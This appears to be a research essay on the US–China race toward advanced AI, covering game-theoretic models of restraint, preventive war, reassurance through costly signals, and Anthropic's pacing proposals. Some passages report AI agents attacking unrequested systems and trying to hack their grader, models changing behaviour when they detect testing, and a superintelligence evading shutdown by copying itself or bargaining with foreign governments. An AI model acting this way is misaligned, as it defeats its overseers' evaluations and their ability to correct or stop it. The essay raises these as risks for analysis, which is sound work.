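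The threshold doesn't depend on which country would win an open race, because a country that builds alone always gets there first. Parity does lower the trust needed for a pause. A country that would win 90 percent of open races needs 59 percent confidence that its rival will pause too, compared with 44 percent for level countries, because a strong leader gives up more if it pauses and its rival doesn't. This result favours parity, whereas the extension of RAND's game counts against it, because restraint means different things in the two games. Under RAND's baseline strategy, somebody still builds AGI, and a country with a big lead will probably be first even if it holds back. In a complete pause, it gives up that advantage.

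The same post quotes a better objection than Ash's, from Aschenbrenner, but doesn't fully answer it. He argues that governments which take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that economic and military predominance is at stake. In RAND's terms, the belief that raises *c* also raises A − B. If both double, the confidence a country needs stays the same. Hearing that superintelligence is extremely powerful would therefore make governments more cautious only if it increased their fear of disaster by a larger factor than their fear of losing.

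*The Manhattan Trap* gives a reason to think that it should. If superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, a government that lost control of it would face the same threat from its own system. Katja Grace's AI Impacts blog post *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) likewise argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Both arguments are sound if governments believe the danger is real. The LessWrong post's evidence for that belief is mostly remarks by the heads of AI companies, plus a speech in which Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control. Several of the company heads put the risk at 10 percent or more or call it significant. Washington and Beijing would both have to hold this fear. If Washington thought *c* was 20 and Beijing thought it was 8, Beijing would accelerate, and Washington's best reply would be to do the same.

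### Repetition and sabotage

Real governments can change course over time, so Abraham and colleagues add a version of their game with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn smaller returns until it does. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries hold back unless one accelerates, after which both accelerate in every later round.

Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma with *c* at 8, each round without AGI earns a country 5 if both hold back, 4 if both accelerate, and 6 if it alone accelerates. If there is a 90 percent chance that AGI won't arrive in a given round, keeping the bargain is worth 14 more than breaking it. If that chance is 10 percent, breaking the bargain is worth about 3 more. The threat of a future race can restrain a country only if enough rounds are likely to remain before AGI arrives, so restraint is likely to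 fail when both governments think AGI is near.

Restraint is also easier to sustain in the repeated game than it would be in a real race, because a lead doesn't carry over between rounds. A country that accelerates in one round has the same chance of winning the next as it had before. If it could keep its lead, it would gain more by cheating, and punishment might come too late.

In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition. The first game is a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the United States and China the highest growth, but they end up sabotaging each other. Weapons from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the option of striking first each make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds shared dangers that accumulate, such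 as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that doesn't do what its makers want.

Root's result is a reason to doubt that countries at parity would simply put more effort into their own research. If each can damage the other's projects, a country can stay level by slowing its rival instead of speeding itself up. Parity might then last without being peaceful, and both countries would grow more slowly than if they cooperated.

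A more recent paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models agreements to restrain AI and finds that they end sooner when the two countries are more alike. Between equals, an agreement lasts only if a country that broke it would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. Level rivals may therefore be more willing than unequal ones to sign an agreement, but also quicker to abandon it. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses can make an agreement last longer.

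### Followers

Most of these models compare being tied with being ahead, so they cover the race from the leader's position. But when one country leads, the other is behind, and the country that is behind may race hardest.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, and if the more capable company exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, equally capable companies race. When it is high, all-out racing can't last, because even a leader whose rival never slows down gains by slowing briefly. In between, either racing or restraint can last. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

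In the restrained equilibrium, a company that is behind always races until it catches up, while the leader may slow down and wait. Both can slow down only once they are level, and they then advance together no faster than safety allows. The leader won't wait if safety research is too far behind, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to disaster for too long.

The leader's decision also depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that waits gets a payoff of 0.3396 if its rival keeps racing once level, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. If the rival would slow down instead, the leader does better by waiting. Secrecy makes waiting riskier, because the longer a company can keep a new model internal, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival finds out. At intermediate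 levels of risk, restraint cannot be sustained if the rival takes too long to find out.

There is a little experimental evidence that people who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game that lasted at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but it added to the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

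Fernández Domingos and Han expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no difference. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. If the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, the odds that a player would make one too were about 1.8 times as high. When both had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks.

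The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. It was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first choices, and the estimates imply that it disappeared or reversed for a player who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent. The game also differs from a shared catastrophe because only the player who took a risk could be harmed by it. The opponent's behaviour had a stronger and more consistent effect. This fits the coordination games, in which a country races mainly because it expects its rival to.

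### The assumptions that decide the dispute

The most important disagreement is about how much a narrow win is worth. If AI improves gradually, a country that reaches AGI a few months late loses little, so level rivals have no great reason to race. But if AI improved so fast that a few months were decisive, extra effort would matter most when the rivals were level. Goldstein and Salib would still be right that both countries should want to cancel the race, but each would have the strongest reason to fear that the other was only pretending to stop.

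Whether they could cancel it depends on how soon each country would notice the other cheating and how quickly it could recover. In RAND's example, raising *x* from 0.3 to 0.45 reduces the confidence a country needs from 60 percent to 15 percent, with no change in how much either government values winning or fears disaster. Level countries have an advantage because a country that has kept up can restart its programme from nearly the same place, unless the cheater gains too much before anyone notices.

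The United States is ahead at present, so parity in AI models would come about when China caught up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it makes sense for the leader to allow this only if the follower will slow down once it draws level. American leaders would have to judge China's intentions before then, while China would still be racing to catch up whether it meant to slow down at parity or to overtake.

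## Whether a shifting balance invites preventive war

If China catches up in AI, the United States will lose its advantage. If an American company makes a breakthrough first, China's position will get worse, perhaps very quickly. In either case, one government may want to fight before it becomes weaker. But war is destructive, so both would do better to agree on the outcome a war would have produced. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to make such a deal. A state that is growing stronger can't guarantee that it will keep the bargain once it has more power. Robert Powell developed the idea in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). As *Demonstrating Restraint* notes, he showed that a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

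### Why a declining state might attack

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each of two periods, such as influence over a disputed region. One is strong today but declining. If it fought now, it could expect to win 0.6 of the stake in each period. War would reduce each side's gain by 0.05 a period, so fighting now is worth 2 × (0.6 − 0.05), or 1.10, to the declining state.

Both states would do better by agreeing to a 60/40 split in both periods than by fighting. The declining state would get 1.20 instead of 1.10, and the rising state 0.80 instead of 0.70. But suppose the declining state's strength will fall to 0.1 in the second period. The rising state could then get 0.85 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 0.4, whatever it had promised. The declining state could count on only 0.05 in that period, which is what it would get by fighting then. Even if its rival gives it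 the whole stake in the first period, peace is worth only 1.05 in total, less than the 1.10 it would get by fighting at the start, so it fights.

If the declining state's strength will fall only to 0.3, peace can be worth as much as 1.25 to it. The rising state can then prevent a war by giving up at least 0.85 of the stake today. The table shows how the result changes if the new balance lasts longer or war costs more.

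| Case | Strength after the fall | Cost of war per period | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.05 | War |
| Smaller fall | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.25 | Peace |
| Smaller fall that lasts two periods | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.65 | 1.50 | War |
| Large fall, costlier war | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Peace |

A slow decline is less dangerous than a fast one. Suppose a state's strength drops from 0.6 to 0.2 over three periods. If it drops all at once after the first period, fighting now is worth 1.65 to that state and peace is worth at most 1.30. If it drops to 0.4 in the second period and 0.2 in the third, peace can be worth 1.70, because the state is still strong enough in the second period to demand a lot.

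The declining state may also be unsure whether the fall will happen. If a fall to 0.1 would last one period, the state should fight only if it is more than 90 percent sure the fall is coming, but anything above 10 percent is enough if the fall would last nine periods. A government that fears lock-in could therefore have reason to attack on weak evidence, provided it expected to lose little in the war.

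### What nuclear weapons change

In the two-period example with a fall to 0.1, the declining state has no reason to fight if its losses from war would exceed 0.10 a period, only twice the original figure. In a war between nuclear powers, the loss of even one or two cities would surely exceed that.

But a state facing a permanent loss would accept much more damage from war. If it expected to get nothing in the second period, it would accept total damage of up to 0.2. If it expected to get nothing for nine periods after the first, it would accept up to 5, or five times everything at stake in a single period. It probably still would not accept the destruction of its own society, but it might accept a war that stayed limited.

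Nuclear weapons also make large shifts in power less likely, because a country that falls behind in AI but can still retaliate loses much less than the example supposes. Fearon, the best-known theorist of the commitment problem, expects nuclear arsenals to survive advances in AI, which gives him reason to doubt that AI would create a severe commitment problem. He makes this prediction in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection edited by Jim Mitre and colleagues. But a government that came to believe AI would soon defeat its deterrent might feel that it had to use the threat of retaliation before losing it.

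### Whether parity itself is dangerous

In the commitment problem, states fight because their relative strength is changing, and whether they are equal matters little. If strength stays fixed at 50/50 or at 90/10, they can divide the stake accordingly and neither gains by fighting. Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958), gives more reason to worry about parity. Organski argued that peace is most secure when one state is much stronger than the rest, because the weaker states don't dare attack it and it doesn't need to attack them. War becomes most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order draws level with the dominant state. If Organski was right, an American government that accepted parity with China would be giving up the safest arrangement for the most dangerous one.

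Some statistical evidence supports him. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler studied the leading powers since the late nineteenth century. Wars between them came only when one was overtaking another, and overtaking led to war about half the time. Stuart Bremer's "Dangerous Dyads" (1992) found that from 1816 to 1965, wars started more often between states of similar strength than between very unequal ones. In a popular version of the argument, Graham Allison counted 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

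Other researchers disagree. J. David Singer, Bremer and John Stuckey found in 1972 that an even spread of power among the major states coincided with less war in the nineteenth century but more in the twentieth. In "Lost in Transition" (2009), Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino found that great powers rarely overtake each other, that they have mostly done so peacefully, and that these transitions more often result from wars than cause them. Great-power wars are also so rare that a single world war can account for several of a study's cases. Allison's count depends heavily on which rivalries he chose to include, and neither of his two cases since 1945 led to war.

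Organski and Kugler found no wars between leading states that were equal in power but not overtaking each other. This suggests that the danger comes from one state passing the other, as the commitment problem would predict, so their results are less damaging to parity than they first appear. But Organski expected the challenger to start the war, whereas the commitment problem gives the declining state the motive.

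These studies also mostly measure parity by the size of economies, populations and armed forces, which is not the kind of parity that matters for AI. Two countries with equal armies in 1914 could each hope to win a war, but two countries that can both retaliate with nuclear weapons can't hope to disarm each other. The Cold War is not a clear test of whether that makes parity safe, because the Soviet economy was always much smaller than the American one. A follower of Organski can credit American superiority for the peace, while a follower of Waltz or Jervis can credit nuclear weapons.

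For the United States and China, reaching parity may therefore be riskier than staying there. If China catches up slowly and both governments expect it to stop at parity, neither has much to gain from war. But if Washington expects China to pull ahead, parity is only a stage in America's decline, and the argument for acting early gets stronger as China approaches it.

### Whether a bid for superintelligence would invite attack

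*The Manhattan Trap* applies this reasoning to a United States that is about to win the AI race. Katzke and Futerman recognise that an all-out nuclear war would threaten China as much as American superintelligence would. They argue that Beijing might instead launch a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. Since Washington would also want to avoid nuclear war, it might not retaliate with nuclear weapons. If China thought such an attack could erase the American lead, it might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity.

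They see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war in such a race:

1. China does not understand what superintelligence would mean.
2. The United States hides how close it is.
3. China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race itself.

They reject the first condition because people who want to race assume that China does understand. They think a project is unlikely to stay secret because it would need so much power, equipment and staff. The last condition requires a close race, which they consider dangerous because each side would risk losing if it slowed down for safety. Still, a close race gives parity some support, since a country with a fair chance of winning it has less reason to start a war than one that is sure to lose.

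Katzke and Futerman also point to a dilemma about spying. If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and the United States gains little from its expensive project. If security is good enough to stop the theft, China may attack instead. This is a strong objection to a plan that relies on pulling far ahead in secret, but it is awkward for a government, which can hardly leave its laboratories unguarded to calm a rival.

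The argument for a limited attack is weaker. Beijing would have to be confident that the attack would do lasting damage and that Washington would accept the loss without a much larger war. A government that feared American power enough to attack would be relying on American restraint for its survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is concrete evidence of it.

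That disbelief is not very reliable protection. The same article quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also argues that states might risk nuclear war over a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan makes matters worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. A crisis there could give Beijing a reason to fight unrelated to superintelligence, and fear of falling behind in AI could make both sides less willing to back down.

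The historical record supports the sceptics. Israel bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States and Israel bombed Iran's in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. A Chinese attack on American data centres would be far riskier than any of these operations.

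Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider which political conditions make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to three AGI scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. More surprisingly, they find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks, which can include strikes too small to count as wars.

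The commitment problem helps explain why a monopolist might be more dangerous. A country with the only AGI is very strong now but would become weaker once its rival caught up. If war was worth 0.9 to it now and would be worth only 0.5 later, fighting would be worth 1.70 over two periods and peace at most 1.45. A country trying to prevent a monopoly, by contrast, would have to attack a rival that is already ahead. By this logic, the United States is more likely than China to start a preventive war over AI, because it is more likely to have the monopoly.

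The incentive for preventive war also depends on how much AGI helps in war. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI's first-mover advantages are smaller than people might expect. Modern armed forces have already adapted to dangerous opponents in ways that would limit easy victories even for a perfect intelligence, and the obstacles to one great power defeating another would remain. If leaders accept this, they have less reason to develop AGI in secret or at great speed, or to attack first.

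The risk depends heavily on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for government advisers. If they persuade leaders that AI will transform the balance of power, they may make an attack more likely, but if they say little, leaders will be unprepared when powerful AI arrives. It is probably best to tell leaders how uncertain the shift is as well as how powerful AI could be, because in the two-period example even a state facing a large fall in power had to be 90 percent sure of that fall before it fought.

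### How people behave in exercises

Beliefs mattered a great deal in an exercise that RAND ran six times and described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Participants advised the American president after learning that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later in the exercise, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI first and asked for the government's support.

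Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Participants who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Many wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last, the factor that determines whether there is war in the two-period example.

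Play was more violent in another game, *Intelligence Rising*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) analyses how the game models a race to radically transformative AI. Katzke and Futerman report that countries running second in the game regularly turn to direct military conflict. Unless an earlier treaty protects their autonomy, these countries tend to see the leader's AI as a threat to their existence.

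Neither exercise gives a probability of war. Players don't suffer real losses, and because they know the game is about transformative AI, they are unlikely to dismiss it as science fiction, as real leaders might. RAND's participants advised only the American side, so we learn little about how a Chinese government would act if it were about to lose. The exercises are better evidence of how people reason. People who have thought about the same crisis for hours can still disagree about whether being first matters, and their advice depends on their answer. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page reports hundreds of such simulations, so researchers may eventually be able to compare that reasoning across many groups.

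### Leading while reassuring the other side

Accepting parity is one way to avoid preventive war, because it prevents the shift in power that might cause one. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes another, in which the United States would keep its lead, even if that lead became a decisive strategic advantage, but would convince its rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest call such a use "trampling". They argue only that governments should compare restraint with other strategies, not that it is the best one.

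A promise is not enough, because an aggressive government would make the same one. Patell and Guest therefore look for costly signals, which are actions that reveal a government's intentions or change its incentives because they involve some loss. They sort these signals by when the government takes the loss and whether it can avoid it.

| Kind of cost | When the United States pays | Example | Effect on an aggressive government |
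|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | Loss of reputation after a public pledge | Restrains it if the cost exceeds the gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI obey published rules | It pays, then breaks the promise |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | It pays, and still breaks the promise |
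| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | AI chips held abroad as a deposit | Restrains it if the deposit exceeds the gain |

Sunk costs don't show China that an American government is peaceful, because an aggressive government would be willing to spend more than a restrained one to look peaceful. Suppose the United States would lose 5 from a preventive war, and an aggressive government would gain 10 from dominating China. A restrained government would spend up to 5 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 15, because avoiding the war would also give it the chance to dominate China.

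Tying hands can work without revealing anything about intentions. If breaking the promise would lower the United States' payoff by 12, even the aggressive government would do worse by dominating China than by keeping its word, so China wouldn't need to know which kind of government it faced.

But the promise weakens as American power grows. If better AI raises the value of domination from 10 to 50, the penalty of 12 no longer deters an aggressive government. The penalty may also shrink. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate, and a country that dominates the world may no longer need their cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. It is a case of the commitment problem in which the United States is the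 rising state that can't guarantee its later behaviour.

They add that intentions can change, which they call the type shift problem. Elections bring in new leaders, and leaders who never expected to dominate anyone may decide to once they can. Suppose Beijing thinks domination would be four times as bad as a preventive war, so it would attack if it thought the chance of domination was above 25 percent. If it trusted the present American government completely but saw a 10 percent chance each year of the United States turning aggressive, the chance that this had happened would reach 27 percent by the end of the third year. Regular diplomacy might help by giving Beijing fresh evidence of American intentions, but assurances are weak evidence when so much is at stake.

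Restraint looks more practical when China is unsure about the threat. With the same 25 percent limit, if Beijing were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, Washington would have to convince it that the chance of American aggression was below 25 percent. If Beijing instead saw a 60 percent chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would gain it if it was possible, it would hold back as long as it thought aggression was less than about 69 percent likely. This is the best argument for restraint, since even modest reassurance could prevent a war when the fear behind it is uncertain. The argument would fail once the evidence of an American breakthrough became convincing.

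### Taking the option away

Patell and Guest's most ambitious idea is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make trampling impossible or extremely difficult. The United States could build AI that lacked the abilities needed for trampling, or AI that had them but refused to use them against other countries, even when its operators asked.

Developers don't yet know how to make AI refuse such requests reliably. China would also have to verify that the AI systems it knew about obeyed the rule and that the United States had no secret ones. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals, so an inspection would have to show that nobody had done so. Even an obedient system could invent technology that people then used for an attack, or help to build a successor without the restriction. A rule that prevented all of this would block a great deal of useful research and make AI harder to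 correct if its makers had chosen the wrong rule.

A deposit is easier to imagine. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked China, the host country could seize or destroy them. But the chips would have to be valuable enough to matter to a country that AI had made far richer, and the United States might be strong enough to take them back by force. Patell and Guest suggest that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, which would force the United States to strike in two places at once.

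Patell and Guest also consider "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. The weapons would have to recognise an attack correctly, and each side would have an incentive to trick them. A weapon that shuts down when it crosses into another country's airspace would be easier to build and inspect. Or the United States could arrange for its own important systems to lock if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent because United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. No government is close to accepting such arrangements for its own armed forces, and Patell and Guest doubt that the United States would agree to them today.

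Near-term proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published documents that govern AI models' behavior, and giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. Small details could make these measures ineffective. One earlier war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Some reassurances could also cause alarm. For example, new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead other countries to think the United States was about to have them.

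If Burdette and Demelash are right that a state with an AI monopoly is the more likely attacker, a US policy of restraint has another gap. The United States could promise never to threaten China's survival and still bomb its data centres to stop it from catching up. A useful promise would therefore have to cover China's AI programme as well, so the United States would have to let its monopoly end.

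A guarantee of restraint strong enough to reassure China would leave the United States unable to disarm or coerce it, however good American models were, so restraint starts to look like parity. A weaker promise would let the United States keep a dangerous lead and may not reassure China. Patell and Guest acknowledge that it is partly a matter of definition whether a country with powerful but verifiably limited AI has shown restraint or never had a decisive advantage. For a government that wants to keep its commercial lead, such limits might be an easier way to reach rough parity than slowing down its companies until China catches up.

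## Whether a lead or a tie leaves more room for safety

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI give safety as a reason. A country with a large lead can pause to test its systems and fix their faults, but a country in a tie falls behind if it pauses alone. Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his claim that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right, for example by putting extra work into alignment during an intelligence explosion. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

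Suppose American developers stop for six months while Chinese developers carry on. If the United States began 12 months ahead, it is still six months ahead when it restarts, so the pause does no harm if all that matters is being first. If the United States began three months ahead, China catches up halfway through the pause and ends up three months ahead. China's final lead may be a little smaller than that, because once it had passed the last American model, it would have nothing newer to copy. If this halved its speed, China would end up only about a month and a half ahead, but the United States would still have lost first place.

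### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei now relies on a version of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he says that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

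Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment. He wants every frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it, and democratic countries to limit the pace of progress together and coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

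*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. That lead is shorter than the time he wants, which is at least 12 months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a later passage in which he says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even a 12-month lead would only just cover his minimum, and the slowdown would use up all of it. A lead of four to eight months, which fits the public tests of 2026 better, would fall at least four months short.

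A cautious government couldn't use all of its lead. If it thinks it is four to eight months ahead and wants to be sure of staying first, any pause has to be shorter than four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That is true of precautions that take weeks, but spending an extra year or two on safety would also require China to slow down, either because of export controls or by agreement.

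The American lead over China is also different from one company's lead over its American competitors. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic alone stopped for six months, another American company would probably take first place. The United States would keep its lead, but the most advanced AI would be no safer unless that other company was just as careful. To use the national lead for safety, the leading American companies would have to slow down together. Amodei says some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and would need government support.

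### The six-week training delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's decision to hold off on training the model matters much less. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he reports that the group's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its other research, so when it does train the model, it can presumably use whatever its researchers have learned in the meantime.

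Lifland expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law that sets a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic will experiment with one of 14 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how long each would delay two milestones. Lifland assumes that the waiting period applies throughout the coming period of fast progress, and considers the figures for the longer one highly uncertain.

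| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

If China did not also slow down, the longer waiting period could use up most of a four-to-eight-month lead. The pretraining delay uses up almost none of it and gives the world almost no extra time before AI becomes dangerous. But Anthropic also wanted to make the model itself safer, and six weeks of work on that could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same date. Better security also makes the weights harder to steal, so this safety measure helps preserve the lead.

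Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which is far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

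If Lifland is right, a lead of several months adds little to safety, because the leading country still can't take nearly enough time on its own. If several months were enough, the lead would be very valuable, and they might be enough if AI did most of the safety research, since thousands of AI systems could perhaps do years of work in that time. Lifland calls the companies' plans for this nebulous. People would also have to trust the work of AI systems whose own alignment was still in doubt.

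### Whether a leader would use its lead for safety

A country can have extra time and still not use it for safety. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called AI companies' temporary changes to their pace a good first step (Fortune, 2026). He added that companies needed to use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place, and that these still seemed to be missing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the AI industry should regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed a way to slow everyone down.

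Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a company has given anything up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, answered such doubts by pointing to other sacrifices, including moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

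Even if that is true of Anthropic, it might not be true of the American government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that the Trump administration talks of dominance but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). An official who believes that has little reason to give up any part of a lead.

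Trying to build a lead can also damage safety before the lead can be used. Suppose an American project needs 24 months, including six months of safety work, and China needs 30. The United States could double its lead from six months to 12 by skipping the safety work and finishing in 18 months, then do six months of safety work before using the system. Under either plan, the system would be ready after 24 months with six months of safety work, but the second plan would leave all of that work until the end.

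Late safety work has the advantage that researchers can study the system they are worried about instead of a weaker predecessor. But for six months the company would have a powerful system that it barely understood, with little protection against the system's escape or theft. The company would also have to keep its promise to wait just when it had the most to gain from using the system. And if China responded to the faster pace by skipping its own safety work, the American lead might not grow at all.

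Racing also harms safety in less direct ways. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, predicts that it will take time and money away from alignment research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety. Amodei admits that companies face a similar problem, since Anthropic can do most to improve its competitors' safety practices when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz answers that a company can set a good example from second place or a tie for first.

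### What the country behind does

Dearnaley argues that a careful developer would be wrong to stop alone if things would turn out well 80 percent of the time with that developer in front, but only 60 percent of the time with anyone else. Amodei reasons similarly about countries. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he says that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing.

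This reasoning works if only the winner's AI matters. But the country that comes second may finish its system too, and a large gap might make that country less careful. Some models and one small experiment suggest that competitors who fall behind take more risks, though this evidence is thin. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker state that is losing ground might be tempted to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

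Suppose that in a tie, each country has a 20 percent chance of losing control of its AI. If both finish and the two risks are independent, there is a 36 percent chance that at least one of them loses control. Now suppose a large lead lets the United States reduce its own risk to 10 percent, while fear of defeat raises China's to 30 percent. The combined risk is then 37 percent, slightly higher than in the tie despite the extra American care.

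The result changes if the leader can make the follower's AI safer or stop its development. If the United States shared its safety methods and they reduced China's risk to 10 percent as well, the combined risk would fall to 19 percent. If it could stop China from finishing its AI, the risk would be 10 percent, but doing that against China's will might require something close to a decisive strategic advantage. The safety argument for a lead therefore depends on what the leader would do after reaching safe AI first. A leader that did neither would have to hope that its own AI could protect it from the follower's mistakes.

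### Loss of control as a shared danger

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung published their case against racing to superintelligence in October 2026. They argue that the United States might lose the race, that the race might lead to war, and that both countries might lose control of AI. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races, and reducing one can increase the other. A bigger American lead makes a Chinese victory less likely, but Bauschard warns that it could make China think its time to act is running out.

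People could lose control of a system because its developers gave it the wrong objective. They could also lose control because training rewards a system's behaviour without revealing the reasons for it, so a system with quite different goals could behave well until circumstances changed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that frontier models can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes adjust their behaviour. A superintelligent system could do great harm without being conscious or hostile, for example by using resources that people need.

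Switching such a system off might not work either, because it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. The same article quotes Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its code to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. A government far behind in the AI race would probably find such an offer more tempting than one that had kept pace.

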